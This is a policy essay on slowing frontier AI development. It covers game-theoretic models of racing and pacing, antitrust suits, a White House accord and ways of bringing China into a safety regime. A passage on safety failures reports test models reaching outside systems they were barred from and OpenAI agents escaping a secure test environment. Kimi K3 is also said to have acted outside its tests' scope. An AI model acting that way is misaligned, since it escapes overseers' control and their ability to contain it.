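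Leicht, in his discussion with Singer, doubts that partial restraint achieves much, since almost as much risk would remain if a single major developer defected. On his view, the benefit comes only when everyone holds back, so each member knows that leaving would ruin the arrangement, which makes the group easier to hold together. But China could also ruin it by racing, unless its models were too far behind to be dangerous. Anyone who agrees with Leicht therefore has a stronger reason than the example suggests either to bring China in or to keep it well behind.

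### Two firms and a safety threshold

The example treats restraint as a single decision. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), models two firms that can change their speed at any time and respond to each other. It examines when profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government making them.

Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing). A safety threshold, which stands for the state of safety research and public preparedness, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while both firms' models are below the threshold. Once the better model passes it, a disaster can happen at any time and permanently end both firms' profits, and the risk may grow the further that model gets past the threshold. A firm's profits grow at rate *α* with its own progress and shrink at rate *β* with its rival's, and *α* is larger than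 *β*.

Fudenberg and Koh sum up the danger of racing in one number, the effective hazard. It is the constant risk of disaster that would make racing from the threshold exactly as unattractive as it really is. They look for equilibria, situations in which neither firm would gain by changing its own behaviour:

- If the hazard is below (1 − *g*) × (*α* − *β*), the firms race, and no equilibrium of the kind they mainly study keeps both of them at the threshold.
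- If it is between that figure and (1 − *g*) × *α*, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If it is above (1 − *g*) × *α*, pacing is an equilibrium and racing whatever happens is not.

The first limit is (1 − *g*) × (*α* − *β*), the extra profit growth the firms get if both race instead of keeping level with safety. When the hazard is smaller than this, the extra growth is worth the danger. The second limit is (1 − *g*) × *α*, the growth a leader gives up if it slows to the speed of safety while its rival races regardless. When the hazard is larger than this, the leader gains more from a period of safety than it loses by slowing.

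In the middle range, the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. In one of the paper's cases, *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and *g* is 0.5, which puts the limits at 0.5 and 1, and the hazard is 0.9. A leader at the threshold is deciding whether to slow down while its rival catches up. If it expects the rival to then pace alongside it, slowing down is the better choice. If it expects the rival to race on, slowing down is worth 0.3396 per unit of its starting profit and racing at once is worth 0.3448, so it races.

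Faster safety progress lowers both limits, which favours pacing. Patience does the same, because patient firms give more weight to the greater dangers of a long race. Delay favours racing, because once models are far above the threshold, safety would take so long to catch up that even firms otherwise willing to pace would race.

In the pacing equilibrium, the leader waits while the follower races to catch up, and both pace only once they are level. This fits badly with the defenders' plan, because the leader gives up its lead, which Amodei expects America to keep, in exchange for safety. The model gives a follower no reason to slow down while it is still behind.

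Fudenberg and Koh write about firms and say only in a footnote that their results "might also apply" to competition between the United States and China. They have good reason to be cautious. A disaster in their model costs the firms only their profits, whereas a government would also count its citizens' lives, which should make it more willing to pace. But a government might also fear a rival's victory far more than a firm fears losing market share. And like the earlier two-player models, this one doesn't include a bloc.

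### Models the public cannot see

In the case described so far, each firm can see how capable its rival is. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a case where a new model becomes visible only after a fixed lag, because companies' best models are private at first. A firm that cheats on a slowdown can then race unnoticed until the lag ends. When its rival finds out and starts racing too, the firm that cheated keeps the lead it has built.

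Using the same values as before, a discount rate of 3 and a constant risk above the threshold, their formula gives the longest lag at which pacing survives:

| Hazard | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | None: pacing fails at any lag |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1.1 | Any lag |

The units of time are arbitrary, so only the relative lengths of the lags matter. The firms can tolerate a lag about seven times as long when the hazard is 0.9 as when it is 0.6. When models are hidden, both firms may also race at every level of danger.

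Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). The pause protects the public from those models, but it also leaves rivals knowing less about what Anthropic can do. Unless someone reports on the internal models, this lengthens what Fudenberg and Koh call the lag.

They suggest that embedded evaluators could do this, and name METR, which began working with Anthropic in the autumn. In November METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Rivals could hardly have learned that from Anthropic's products. Singer warns that the science of verification is young and that nobody yet knows what is technically possible. Evaluators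 inside American companies would also tell the bloc nothing about Chinese companies.

### Support without an agreement

Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind joined Altman and Musk in backing Amodei's first essay on the day it appeared. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies had signed a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. The signatories, who included high-ranking staff, acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

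Leicht said in September that the companies would next have to agree on what counts as paced development, and then on whether embedded evaluators, government agencies or the companies themselves, investigating one another, would check it. He said the government would have to remove legal barriers, write the agreement into law so that nobody could defect, and eventually extend it abroad. Leicht had heard little substantive engagement with Amodei's ideas from the rest of the industry.

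The legal barriers appeared within a week. On 18 September four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, and asked to represent every paying subscriber in the country. They argue that the four companies agreed to slow down, that this makes the subscriptions less valuable, and that antitrust law forbids such an agreement whatever its purpose. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to the companies asking Congress or the White House for rules, according to AP's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

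The plaintiffs' distinction between agreed and independent restraint matches the economics. American courts treat an agreement between competitors much more harshly than separate decisions that happen to coincide. The pacing that Fudenberg and Koh describe needs no agreement because each firm watches its rival and responds, so it might survive a lawsuit that would defeat a signed pact. But it works only when the danger is moderate or high and the firms can see each other's progress.

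In his first essay, Amodei asked the government to mediate talks between the companies, or at least to enable them. AI companies have since asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust liability. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Critics who otherwise have little in common with the administration are also suspicious. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse and proposes ways to hold safety talks without an exemption.

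The objection has some force. An exemption broad enough to let the companies agree to slow down could also let them agree to keep newcomers out. A narrow one, limited to sharing safety findings and test results, would carry less of that risk, but it would not let them agree on how fast to develop AI.

### China in the American argument

Trump responded the day after the essay appeared. He blamed unnamed "negative forces" for the warnings and told reporters that the United States was leading China, adding, "frankly, I want to keep it that way". *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he accepted the need for some regulation without giving details, and that he thought winning would itself help with the risks. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) describes Congress as too divided to act and major safety legislation as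 unlikely before a serious incident.

The coalition example represents Trump's worry as a cost of 1.6 instead of 1. The worry also matters politically, because anyone inside the bloc who wants to escape a limit can cite it for as long as China stays outside and has not accepted the same limit. They can do so even if China is not speeding up and there is no evidence of Chinese progress.

Gilad Abiri, who wrote the Caixin article on what the two governments should discuss next, had attacked this way of thinking in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (August 2025). He argued that each country drops safety rules for fear that the other will gain an advantage, which gives the other a reason to do the same. He thought this was a mistake even for a country that cared only about winning. The measured gap between the best American and Chinese models had shrunk from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, so governments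 were giving up lasting protection for a lead that might vanish within months. He also thought the argument persisted because it suited technology companies that disliked regulation. Several of those companies have since asked to slow down, which counts against that explanation, although critics of the antitrust exemption would say that slowing down together suits them just as well.

As Jervis would expect, fear of China unites American politicians and several allies behind chip controls, because the controls weaken China. The same fear divides them over restraining their own AI development, since that would give China time to catch up.

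Trump has used China as a reason not to slow down. Bringing Beijing into the talks would weaken that argument, but he has resisted doing so. A week after the September summit set up a dialogue on AI, he rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

The same concern limits even people who want to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", and his first reason is that authoritarian states must not build AI first. But according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei tells those who object to any slowdown that America has other ways of holding China back and a big enough advantage to take reasonable precautions. He also backs three bills on chips. This position is bolder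 than Anthropic's in May, when the company wanted a lead of 12 to 24 months first. It may be right for modest precautions, but it doesn't settle how much slowing the present lead would allow.

### Promises made and limits kept

On 29 September Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Musk's AI company and the chipmaker Nvidia. They agreed to monitor their models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor, and put an independent board committee in charge of the whole system. They also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

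The accord does not limit how fast anyone develops AI and creates no legal duties. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". David Sacks, his AI adviser, wrote as if the matter were settled, but Amodei, who signed the accord, told reporters it was only a start. The same day, OpenAI launched a series of products meant to make its AI more persistent and independent.

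Amodei's second essay goes further and outlines a federal law built on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. He wants the law to set a minimum that states, which have made most American AI law so far, can add to. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by carelessness even if they comply with the law.

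The speed limit, the newest idea, would make a company wait a set time before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted 14 days as an experiment and may lengthen the wait. The Straits Times attributes the gap to pressure from investors and rivals.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026) compares the original plan to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 50. After reading the second essay, he changed the 50 to 85. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would follow once self-improvement takes off. Waits of 14 days for each would total 84 days. Waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, close to the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. Both totals overstate the delay,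 because older models can continue doing research during the wait.

Anthropic has also delayed the pretraining of its next model, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. The company says the delay freed more people to work on security and monitoring, and that they found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its systems. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" when American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

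| Step | Who has taken it | Effect on pace | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public support for pacing | Heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind | None by itself | No common limit announced |
| White House accord | Five developers and Nvidia | None: covers controls and audits | Voluntary |
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic | None directly, but rivals can see more | METR has published findings |
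| Delay to pretraining | Anthropic | At least six weeks | Under way until January, or longer |
| Waiting period for new models | Anthropic | Up to 14 days for each frontier model | Newly announced |
| Pause in general releases | Anthropic | Slows sales, not internal research | In force |

The delay to pretraining is the only substantial limit that a company is already keeping, and nobody can know until January how long it will last. It also involves only one member of the bloc, Anthropic. In the coalition example, a developer that holds back alone loses 0.7. Anthropic may be holding back anyway because it values safety more than the example assumes, or because it gains something from restraint that its rivals do not.

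Amodei's "race to the top" is an explanation of the second kind. Many of Anthropic's recruits join because of its safety practices, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was why. Those companies then become more interested in the same practices, he writes, and customers sometimes have a similar effect. If restraint won back half of what members gave up by it, a self-enforcing group in the example would need only two members. Mowshowitz thinks the strategy has a serious drawback, because a company that stays in front to pull others towards safety also pulls them towards superintelligence. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field. Recruits may also reward visible practices, such as admitting evaluators, more readily than a slower research programme they cannot see.

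### Safety failures as a motive for caution

Over the past few months the companies have grown more cautious even as Chinese models improved, which suggests that China's absence is not the main obstacle to restraint. The obvious reason for their caution is their own accidents. Mascellino recounts that by the time Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta signed the accord, all three had disclosed that models under test had reached outside systems they were not supposed to access. In late September OpenAI said that its agents had escaped a secure test environment again and that it was pausing training for a second time, according to a headline on Fortune's site. Altman said the company would put off going public until it could "make confident safety decisions".

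In Fudenberg and Koh's model, accidents like these would raise the firms' estimate of the hazard. If the estimate passed the upper limit, a leader would choose to slow down for a time even if its rival never did, and the argument about China would be much weaker. Singer thinks the companies already see slowing down as in their enlightened self-interest, and leaves open whether China will use the time to gain ground or face similar problems with its own models.

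The evidence for this view has limits. Amodei presents Anthropic's delay as a voluntary higher standard and writes that no incident, or credible concern about one, prompted it. A pause after an accident may last only until engineers fix the fault. OpenAI launched products in the same month that it paused training, which suggests that fear of accidents can stop one project without slowing the whole company.

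Safety failures seem to be the companies' main reason to slow down, and the rivals they watch most closely are American, as Amodei's remark about being a few months apart implies. The White House's main reason not to require a slowdown seems to be China. A treaty with Beijing would therefore remove the president's objection without reducing competition between Anthropic and OpenAI, while a domestic law would limit that competition but leave his objection in place.

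The prospects for a law have improved a little. Democrats won the midterm elections and will control both houses of Congress from January, according to Parekh's *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (2026). Trump can still veto what they pass, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house. The industry is also divided. Parekh notes that Amodei and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, have disagreed all year about China and open-source AI.

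### The allies, and whether Washington would bind itself

Few American allies have frontier companies of their own to slow down, so a pacing bloc would need their help to keep slower or more expensive American models from losing the market to Chinese ones. If allied businesses switch to Chinese open-weight models, the American companies' cost of restraint rises, as it does from 1 to 1.6 in the example.

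Allied governments have reasons to let their businesses switch. A downloaded model is cheap, users can adapt it to local languages, and no foreign government can cut off access to it, as Washington did with Anthropic's newest models in June. Some allies were hedging before then. In November 2025 AI Singapore, the national AI programme, released a version of its Southeast Asian language model built on Alibaba's Qwen, after building earlier versions on models from Meta and Google. Singapore signed Pax Silica the following month.

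Joining an American supply-chain pact has not stopped an ally from using Chinese models, and the draft State Department letter against joining rival frameworks shows that American officials worry about divided loyalties. To protect a slowdown, Washington would have to ask allies for more, such as limits on using Chinese models in government or sensitive industries. Allies might agree to that on security grounds, but they would find it harder to accept a general ban meant to protect American companies' revenue while those companies slowed down.

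They would also want to know whether Washington accepted the same limits, and its record gives them reason to doubt it. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report safety tests of their most powerful models, and Trump revoked it on his first day in office in 2025. The United States was the first country to sign the 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests, but the Senate rejected it three years later. An AI treaty would need the same two-thirds majority in the Senate, and Trump opposes any global scheme.

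A federal law would reassure allies more than an executive order or a voluntary accord, because a later president could not cancel it alone. An ally concerned about its own businesses may well wait for such a law before it restricts Chinese models. While it waits, American companies face competition from those models, which makes restraint expensive, and they can cite that competition when arguing against the law.

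## Starting without China and letting it join later

The allies can decide in what order countries join, so they do not have to either shut China out for good or do nothing until it agrees. A good order would give Beijing less reason to see the regime as containment and leave the members enough room to slow down. Researchers and former officials have proposed or implied four orders.

| Order | Who accepts limits first | When China comes in | Chip controls in the meantime |
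|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure before talks | Nobody, until China negotiates | Once the American lead is wide | Tighter |
| Club with published terms | The allies | When it accepts the same limits | In force, with a stated way out |
| United States and China first | Both together | At the start | Aimed at countries outside the treaty |
| Parallel restraint | Each country separately | There is nothing to join | Unchanged, and not up for negotiation |

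### Pressure before talks

McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, argues that Beijing will not accept real limits while it thinks it can catch up. He worked on chip policy in Biden's White House. He wrote the article before the May 2026 summit, and his plan runs as follows:

1. Washington opens a dialogue that covers only safety and refuses to discuss export controls in it.
2. It closes the gaps in the controls, including smuggling, rented computing power and sales of chipmaking tools.
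3. The American lead, which he puts at eight months, grows to 18 or 24.
4. Chinese leaders see a wide and growing gap, and decide that even modest limits on American AI are worth a deal.
5. China keeps the deal because it fears that superior American models would detect cheating and that Washington would retaliate.

McGuire thinks the alternatives are worse. Washington could let China catch up and hope it behaves, or wait for an AI disaster as frightening as the Cuban Missile Crisis. He notes that American and Soviet negotiators achieved nothing on nuclear weapons before that crisis and signed two agreements within nine months of it. China had no such experience, and its military strategists describe arms control as a struggle in which great powers protect their advantages.

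The plan is most likely to fail at the third step, because it takes too long. A lead measured in months cannot grow by more than one month per month. Widening the lead from eight months to 18 would take at least ten months even if Chinese progress stopped completely, and 20 if China advanced at half the American speed. American companies would have to keep going at full speed throughout to widen it. Amodei's warning in September was about the next six to twelve months.

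Beijing can also put pressure on Washington. Perry World House attributes the Trump administration's softer line on technology to alarm at China's restrictions on rare earths. Washington would have to withstand the same threat to start a regime without China.

A different objection to the fourth step is that, in Roussel and colleagues' model, a wider gap makes the follower less willing to pause. McGuire could reply that the states in that model cannot sign an enforceable deal. Both would rather pause together than race together, and only the temptation to cheat stops them, so a leader that could catch and punish cheating could solve the problem. But he also writes that nobody could verify an agreement with China today. His plan therefore depends on future American AI models detecting violations that inspectors now cannot.

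This sequence openly confirms the view that the regime is meant to contain China. Its members can slow down only at the end, if China has not caught up by then.

### A club with published terms

In the second sequence, the allies would first accept limits and inspections themselves, publish both, and admit any state that accepted the same ones. Nobody has fully designed such a club for AI, but Belfield's chip agreement and the Montreal Protocol contain most of the elements. A new member would gain a vote on later changes and escape the penalties that the club imposes on outsiders.

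Fixing the terms for joining in advance matters because negotiating them later can take many years. China negotiated for 15 years, from 1986 to 2001, to join the world trade system, partly because each existing member could demand concessions. The lead in AI would be gone long before a negotiation of that length ended.

The members would have to decide whether to limit how capable AI becomes or how fast it advances. A ceiling on capability or training compute lets a follower catch up with the leader. A rule about pace, such as Amodei's waiting period for new models, slows everyone equally and keeps the leader ahead. Salib and Goldstein's argument implies that China would join a club with a ceiling but refuse one that only limited pace. American politicians would probably prefer a limit on pace.

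The club is most likely to fail before China has to decide whether to join. If the members do not keep to their own limits, joining on the published terms would mean accepting limits that China's rivals do not follow.

Critics can also object that China would have no reason to join quickly. It could stay outside, study the members' published safety work, catch up during their slowdown and then join as an equal. One reply is that the members want China to use their safety work, because a careless follower endangers them too. They could also announce that the slowdown will end on a set date unless China has joined.

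A fixed end date would suit this club better than the usual right to withdraw after giving notice. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends four months' notice of withdrawal because that is the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre, but he assumes that China is a member and that the outsiders are far behind. With China outside and three to ten months behind, a member that had to wait four months before speeding up could lose most of its lead.

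Starting without China and letting it join later does better than pressure on the first test, provided outsiders can see the limits. On the second test, members can slow down only for as long as their current lead allows.

### The United States and China first

MIRI's governance researchers propose starting with both the United States and China. Their draft treaty, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would have the two countries form an Executive Council and recruit others. The council could admit more members, and it could amend the treaty only by consensus.

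The draft prohibits any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek used to train R1. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips provide, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. The draft also restricts research into better algorithms, because the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by about two thirds every year. Without that restriction, developers could eventually build dangerous models while staying under the limit.

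Scher and colleagues describe one path to the treaty, which they call a hypothetical scenario and not a recommendation:

1. The two presidents issue a joint declaration. It includes a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure.
2. Officials set up secure channels, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential systems, and give notice of large training runs.
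3. The two countries negotiate limits and test ways of checking how each side uses its chips.
4. The treaty takes effect, and the world spends the time it gains on making superintelligence safe.

In September the two governments announced an incident channel, which belongs to the second stage, although they have not completed the first. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Trump said on 20 November that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails". But at the same summit Trump opposed global regulation of AI, according to *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026).

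The path is most likely to break down between the second and third stages, when the two sides would have to move from exchanging reports to admitting inspectors. Scher and colleagues expect each side to assume that the other is hiding chips. They want inspectors to have continuing physical access to data centres at first, because no remote method is reliable yet.

The draft may also be out of date. It limits training but lets companies keep using existing models, and Scher and colleagues warn that this would not be enough once models could do much of the work of AI research. Amodei says that models began to speed up that work around the summer of 2026. A treaty signed now might have to control how companies use their models, which would require more intrusive inspections.

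The main objection is that the United States would give up its lead and trust its chief rival. Scher and colleagues accept the loss of the lead and say that the treaty is designed for countries that distrust each other. They consider even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable. *The Coalition* (2025), an essay from the same group, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also argues from history that enemies join forces against a greater danger. Athens and Sparta did so against Persia, and Britain and the Soviet Union did so against Germany. China's Nationalists and Communists suspended a civil war to fight Japan.

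The essay concedes that the threat from AI may not look clear, external or possible to defeat. The most serious of these problems is that it may not look external. Britain had nothing to gain by helping Hitler, whereas a government that believes it can control superintelligence may hope to win with it. A coalition would therefore need both governments to doubt that they could control it. There is a little evidence of such doubt in China. On 16 November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. But the article did not call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's view and not a change of policy.

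Of the orders that set binding limits, this one does the most to weaken the view that the regime is meant to contain China, because China would help write the rules. Both countries stop together, so the members need a smaller lead, although a mutual pause becomes harder to sustain over time. But this order creates new outsiders, because the draft calls for chip export controls on countries that stay out. Beijing would have to help deny technology to others after years of opposing that practice, and its partners in the World AI Cooperation Organization would probably object.

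### Parallel restraint without a treaty

The fourth order has no founding members. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, calls it "AI safety in parallel". The United States and China each act on AI risks because their own security requires it, whatever the other does. Officials and independent experts then meet to warn each other of new threats and share methods of testing for dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens or evading human control. Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, treats binding agreements as a possible bonus.

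The meetings would also let each side judge how well the other understands a risk. Sheehan thinks American officials can tell from a detailed conversation whether the Chinese side has worked on a problem, though he does not expect them to believe an assurance that China takes it seriously. He thinks such conversations would stop each government from assuming that the other has abandoned safety.

Some safety techniques also make models more capable, so he suggests weighing the gain in safety against the gain in capability. If a technique made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, he would want even an adversary to adopt it.

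Rivals have shared safety methods before. In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, McGuire recalls quiet cooperation with the Russians on permissive action links, which prevent a nuclear weapon from being armed without a code. Both sides wanted the other's weapons to be safe from theft. American and Chinese companies share a similar problem, since Moonshot's Kimi K3 is among the models that have acted outside the intended scope of their safety tests, according to the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*.

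The exchanges could fail first. McGuire writes that at the 2024 talks, the United States sent technical experts and China sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. If that happens again, Sheehan would walk away. He also opposes offering looser controls in return for more safety work, because he thinks a government that concedes half-heartedly will not do the work well.

A government that understands a risk may not act on it. It could run excellent tests and still release the model, or keep racing in secret. Sheehan accepts that his approach may prove insufficient, but argues that the most important decisions will be domestic anyway. Gan's simulation gives him some support, since the risk fell by half when the follower adopted some of the leader's safety findings, which can be shared without a treaty.

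Parallel restraint gives Beijing almost no grounds to complain of containment. But it does nothing to keep a slowdown possible, because neither country promises to wait for the other.

### What including China early would cost

Critics of including China from the start most often object that it would cause delay. The allies already agree on many things, while the United States and China would have to settle their differences over inspection before they could set any limit. Two governments might still finish sooner than a dozen, so most of the delay would come from rivalry rather than the number of countries.

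The rules would also tend to be weaker with China as a member, because consensus on the Executive Council would give Beijing a veto over tightening the treaty as well as loosening it. The Bletchley declaration, which China signed, set no limits on any country.

Inspectors would learn things that companies and armies want to keep secret. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their plan. To check that limits on research are being followed, governments would interview researchers, and perhaps thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Chinese officials would want assurance about American staff, and American officials would want the same about Chinese staff. Testing methods are sensitive too. Sheehan notes that testing for a dangerous ability can be close to working out how to build it.

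McGuire argues more broadly for keeping China out of the management of AI, saying in the podcast that Biden's officials considered joint control and judged it "profoundly more risky" than a large American advantage. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, oppose AI arms control altogether.

Verification would still be a problem when China joined, so delay helps only if the allies use the time to develop inspection methods, for example by checking one another's data centres. They could then offer China a tested system that reveals how companies use their chips without exposing the models. If they developed nothing, they would face the same problem with a smaller lead over China.

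### Making a club look less like containment

Outsiders have to be able to see whether members are keeping to their limits. Embedded evaluators could publish whether each company is complying with its waiting period or compute limit. Beijing might not believe evaluators chosen by Americans, so the club could invite observers from countries that belong to neither bloc.

Scher and colleagues describe stronger guarantees. Members could build chips that stop working unless several countries renew their licences, or put important data centres in third countries that could seize them if the owner broke the rules. A club that accepted such arrangements would give outsiders real power over its members, which is hard to reconcile with a plan for dominance. American companies and the Pentagon would resist the arrangements because they give outsiders that power.

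The club could also keep its safety rules apart from chip controls. *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Zhuang and Sheehan, 2026) describes how China responded to talk of a slowdown with and without such controls. In June and July, Altman, Anthropic executives and more than 1,000 employees of AI companies said that safety might require a slowdown. Chinese media covered the statements, but the government did not respond officially. The condemnation came in September, after Amodei combined a slowdown with tighter controls and criticism of the Communist Party. Zhuang and Sheehan also report that some influential Chinese policy experts are privately interested in pacing.

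The comparison is imperfect because Amodei's essay drew much more attention than the earlier statements, but it suggests that a call to slow down does not by itself provoke Beijing. A club could therefore leave export controls out of its charter, hold its meetings separately from talks on chips, and let its members disagree about the controls.

Stating how the chip controls could be lifted would help too, but it would make chips a reward for accepting safety rules, which conflicts with keeping the two separate. The conflict is smaller for some rules than for others. Sheehan is right that a government cannot do good safety research as a grudging concession. But a ceiling on training runs works whatever the government's motive, as long as inspectors can check it. The allies could therefore exchange tests and safety findings without conditions and link chips only to limits that inspectors can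 measure.

They would also have to say exactly what earns relief. Finke wants conditions for ending an AI agreement to be accurate, so that they track the real danger, and verifiable, so that nobody can dispute whether a country has met them. The two aims often conflict. "Safe development" is accurate but vague, while "no training run above the ceiling for a year" is easy to check but is weaker evidence of safety. None of the treaties he surveyed states the criteria that would end it, so a club that published such criteria would have little precedent to follow. Chinese officials might also doubt that the next president would honour them.

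### Trading chip controls for verified limits

Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist and fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, argued in The New York Times in April 2026 that Washington and Beijing should negotiate on AI safety, as Washington and Moscow had on nuclear weapons. He had supported the chip controls in 2023 but now thought they had failed. He changed his mind partly because people he met on an eight-day visit to China raised AI safety without being asked.

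In an interview with The Wire China that May, he said he would not drop the controls unilaterally but would consider loosening them as a "sweetener" if that secured a deal. Under such a deal, both governments would review powerful models before release, much as regulators review medicines, and would stop companies from publishing the weights of dangerous ones. He argued that other countries would have to follow because none of them can build advanced AI without American or Chinese technology.

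Mallaby acknowledged weaknesses in his case. He estimated that he had held about 30 conversations on AI, and his Chinese translator warned him that the Communist Party was largely unwilling to do anything except accelerate. The legal scholar Jack Goldsmith told him that it would be hard to define forbidden uses of AI in a treaty, since civilian and military AI look much more alike than a reactor and a bomb. McGuire objected that the controls will hurt China more as training requires more compute, so Washington would be trading them away as they become more valuable. Mallaby replies that the controls have left China only about six months behind, and that criminals could use an openly published Chinese model however far ahead America is.

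His deal would do more to reduce misuse than to slow the race, because a review before release leaves companies free to use their models internally. To preserve room for a slowdown, the deal would need limits on training or internal use.

It is also unclear what Beijing would give up for looser chip controls. American and Chinese negotiators did not discuss the controls at the May summit, and Trivium China's *Chip export controls absent from China-US summit* (2026) concluded that easing them was no longer a top priority for Beijing. But Roytburg reported in September that looser controls were among Xi's main requests. Beijing may have wanted better chips than the H200s it was refusing, or it may have changed its position over the summer.

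Washington could limit its own risk by making the concession gradual or reversible. *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (AI Frontiers, 2026) proposes that export rules should protect America's advantage in total compute instead of keeping China a chip generation behind. Under such a rule, China's allowance could rise each year that inspectors confirmed its restraint. Washington could also let American cloud providers rent computing power to Chinese companies. McGuire points out that a provider can cut off a customer, while chips can't be recalled once sold. The November rule on overseas data centres moved in the other direction. Beijing might also reject rented compute because it would leave Chinese companies dependent on American permission.

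Every version of the trade has the same difficulty. Lifting the controls should make Beijing less hostile, but it also shortens the lead that lets the members slow down. In Armstrong and colleagues' formula, the leader's safety equals the gap divided by the enmity. If lifting the controls cut the gap from 0.4 to 0.3, enmity would have to fall by more than a quarter for the race to become safer.

Gan's equation implies that if looser controls quadrupled China's compute, China would need three or four months less to catch a leader that had halted. Giving up that time might be worthwhile if China accepted limits subject to inspection or adopted the allies' safety findings, but not if it only agreed to more talks.

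The chip controls are worth most if decisive capabilities arrive within a few years, as the title of Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* implies. If those capabilities take until the 2030s, China may by then make good enough chips that Beijing has little reason to bargain. Washington would then have missed its chance to trade the controls for concessions.
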